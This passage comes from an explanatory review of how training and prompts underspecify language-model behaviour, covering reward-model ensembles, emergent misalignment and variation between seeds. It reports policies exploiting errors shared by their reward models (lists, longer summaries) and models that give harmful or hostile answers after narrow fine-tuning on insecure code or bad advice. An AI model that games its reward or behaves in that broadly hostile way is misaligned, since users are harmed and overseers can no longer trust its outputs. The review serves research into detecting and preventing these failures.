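An ensemble of five reward models with different pretraining reduced the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger reward model to judge the chosen summaries against ordinary ones. The judge preferred the chosen summary 85.3 percent of the time with a single reward model, 87.3 percent with five that differed only in fine-tuning, and 90.0 percent with five that differed in pretraining. Because the judge had learned from the same preferences as the reward models and might share their errors, they also used a different language model as judge, and ensembles again beat single models.

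The benefit was larger in reinforcement learning with small reward models. On a dialogue task with a weak penalty for moving the language model away from its starting point, the judge's average score was −0.35 with a single reward model, 0.04 with the fine-tuning ensemble and 1.22 with the pretraining ensemble. With a penalty four times as strong, all three scored between 1.4 and 1.5, so the stronger penalty prevented most of the damage even without an ensemble.

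Ensembles of reward models did not prevent failures that all their members rewarded. In the dialogue task, lists made up about 8 percent of the answers in the preference data, but roughly half of the language model's answers after training against the ensemble. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, while summaries from models trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training can move a language model's outputs far from the preference data, where all the reward models make the same mistake.

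A simplified calculation shows why an ensemble can improve the answers and still favour a shared mistake. Suppose a score is the sum of an answer's true quality, an error that all reward models share and an error of the model's own, all independent, with variances of 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The best of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Each part contributes to this excess in proportion to its variance:

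| Scores used to choose among 16 answers | True quality of the chosen answer | Shared error | Models' own error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 1.25 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Average of five | 1.40 | 0.70 | 0.14 |

Averaging cuts the variance of the models' individual errors to 0.1, so the chosen answer is better. But the shared error now accounts for more of the variation in scores, so it raises the chosen answer's score slightly more than before.

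### Narrow lessons with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also produce language models that fit their training data equally well but behave differently elsewhere. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a safety-trained model, after further training on insecure code, gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated prompts such as "I am bored" (described in Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Turner and colleagues produced it with other narrow subjects, such as risky financial advice. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), their work and that of Soligo and colleagues showed it across model families and sizes, even with very small adjustments to the weights.

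A model trained only on bad financial advice can fit its training data either by giving bad advice just about money or by giving bad answers about everything, because the data contain no questions on other subjects. Zhang and colleagues report that Soligo and colleagues compared these two solutions in 2026 and found the general one much easier to reach, as measured by efficiency and stability.

An invented example with two weights shows how a preference for small changes can produce this result. Suppose every question activates a general signal of strength 3 in the network, and financial questions also activate a finance signal of strength 1. Fine-tuning adjusts a weight on each signal, g and f, so that financial questions give an output of 1, which stands for a bad answer:

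3g + f = 1.

The narrow solution, g = 0 and f = 1, and the general solution, g = 1/3 and f = 0, both fit perfectly. A learner that minimises g² + f² chooses g = 0.3 and f = 0.1, which gives a sum of 0.10, compared with 1 for the narrow solution. Its output for a question about any non-financial subject is 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, almost as bad as its output for a financial question. If the training data also include good answers about other subjects, 3g must be 0, and only the narrow solution remains.

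Developers can use the same idea as a defence. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* tests four changes to fine-tuning, including mixing in other training examples and penalising departures from a safe reference model. A defence must prevent the broad effect but still let the model learn the narrow behaviour.

Zhang and colleagues looked for an easier route to the narrow solution. They fine-tuned a model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice under several learning schedules, which set the size of each training step, and searched for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and better behaviour on other subjects. The advantage they found was small and shrank as they evaluated more answers, as it would if it were due to chance. In most cases, the better a model had learned the bad advice, the worse it behaved elsewhere. Like the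 CoinRun agent, these runs all reached the same kind of solution when another kind fitted the training data equally well. But Zhang and colleagues changed only the schedules in this search, and they concede that the runs may have reached different solutions that are all broadly misaligned.

The broad effect is uneven, and part of it may not be generalisation. Average harmlessness scores ranged from 73 to 99 out of 100 across questions, and the model's internal activity before fine-tuning predicted 20 to 50 percent of that variation. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned on human answers to chemistry questions. The most downvoted answers caused more broad misalignment, but the most upvoted ones also caused some. This fits another explanation they discuss, that any further training can overwrite earlier safety training.

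*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions how robust the phenomenon is. A few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, mostly because of a difference in the length of the answers in the training data. When the researchers removed that difference and kept the meaning, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. Length and content had varied together in the data, so two explanations fit the apparent cure equally well. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* adds that measured misalignment depends on the judge that scores the answers, and describes the reason for the broad effect as still contested.

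### Requests that leave requirements out

In work on language models, "underspecified" often describes the request rather than the training. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) uses "task underspecification" for cases in which people describe a task incompletely. Someone who asks for a week's itinerary in China may or may not want a reminder about visas, and a single model could reasonably answer either way. The person can resolve this by adding a sentence to the request. When the training procedure is underspecified, different models could have resulted from it, and changing the request doesn't affect which one the developer released.

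Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured the effect of leaving requirements out of a language model's prompt. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, advising travellers and describing products. They stated ten of the 20 in each prompt and checked the answers against all 20. When a prompt omitted a requirement, the share of answers that met it fell by 22.6 percent on average. Still, in 41.1 percent of cases the models met an unstated requirement at least 98 percent of the time.

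Without instruction, the models got the format right in 70.7 percent of cases, but they met requirements that apply only under certain conditions, such as warning about the weather, in only 22.9 percent. Their success also varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt when requirements were unstated as when they were stated.

Both kinds of underspecification can affect behaviour when a developer replaces the model. If a prompt does not state a requirement, the model's training determines the default, and a new version may have a different one. Between two versions of GPT-4o released in 2024, answers became 48 percent less likely to be easy to skim when the prompt did not ask for this. Across six models in two families, 5.9 percent of unstated requirements were met less often after an update, by a margin of more than 20 percent, almost twice the share for stated ones. The models' developers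 may have changed much more than the random seed between versions, so these results do not isolate the seed's effect.

Stating every requirement made prompts longer, and performance fell by up to 19 percent as they grew. Yang and colleagues improved accuracy by 4.8 percent on average with a program that chose which requirements to state.

Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights, ten examples of arithmetic problems, each with two unknown numbers that the model had to ask for. When a problem had no unknowns, the model still asked a needless question, such as "What's 6?" The ten examples fit both "ask for what is missing" and "always ask something first". But the prompt also included an instruction to give the answer once all the values were known, so the request was complete, and a missing requirement cannot be the whole explanation.

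### How much language models differ by seed alone

The 2019 and 2020 experiments on BERT used a model that is small by current standards, but more recent measurements include models with a few billion weights. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports eight training runs of a model with 1.3 billion weights, each with a different random seed and 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of training data. Accuracy on several standard tests varied greatly between runs, even when the order of the data stayed fixed and only the starting weights changed. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a common test, was relatively stable, so a developer who checked only that test would underestimate the variation.

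Differences between seeds can be as large as the improvements researchers are trying to measure. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) examines whether training on artificial languages first helps a model learn a human one. Across three runs of identical set-ups, some gained in one run and lost in another. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) repeated a similar comparison three times with a model of 3 billion weights. On a test of grammar, the effect ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9, while the ordinary models' scores differed from one another by 1.6 points. Gains on two other tests were large and held for every seed.

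Fine-tuning alone also adds variation. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one fine-tuning recipe with different seeds and tested each resulting model on the same 1,000 questions. The variation between runs was roughly twice the usual 3.4-point margin of error for a test of that size.

Few research groups can afford enough training runs to measure how much results vary between seeds. The main results in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* come from single runs because of the cost. *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026), which compares training algorithms on models of up to about a billion weights, calls repeating every combination with several seeds "computationally impractical". It instead reports nearly identical results from rerunning four of the smaller set-ups with the same seed. This shows that the runs are repeatable, but not how much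 another seed would change the results.

Three runs also give only a rough estimate of the spread between runs. If results are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the measured one. With eight runs, the range narrows to between 0.7 and 2 times. The largest model in these repeated pretraining runs has about a hundredth as many weights as Gopher, which DeepMind trained before 2022. Developers of larger models can more easily vary the fine-tuning seed, but Eisenstein and colleagues found that this misses much of the disagreement that comes from pretraining. The effect of pretraining persisted as their reward models grew from 220 million to 3 billion weights.
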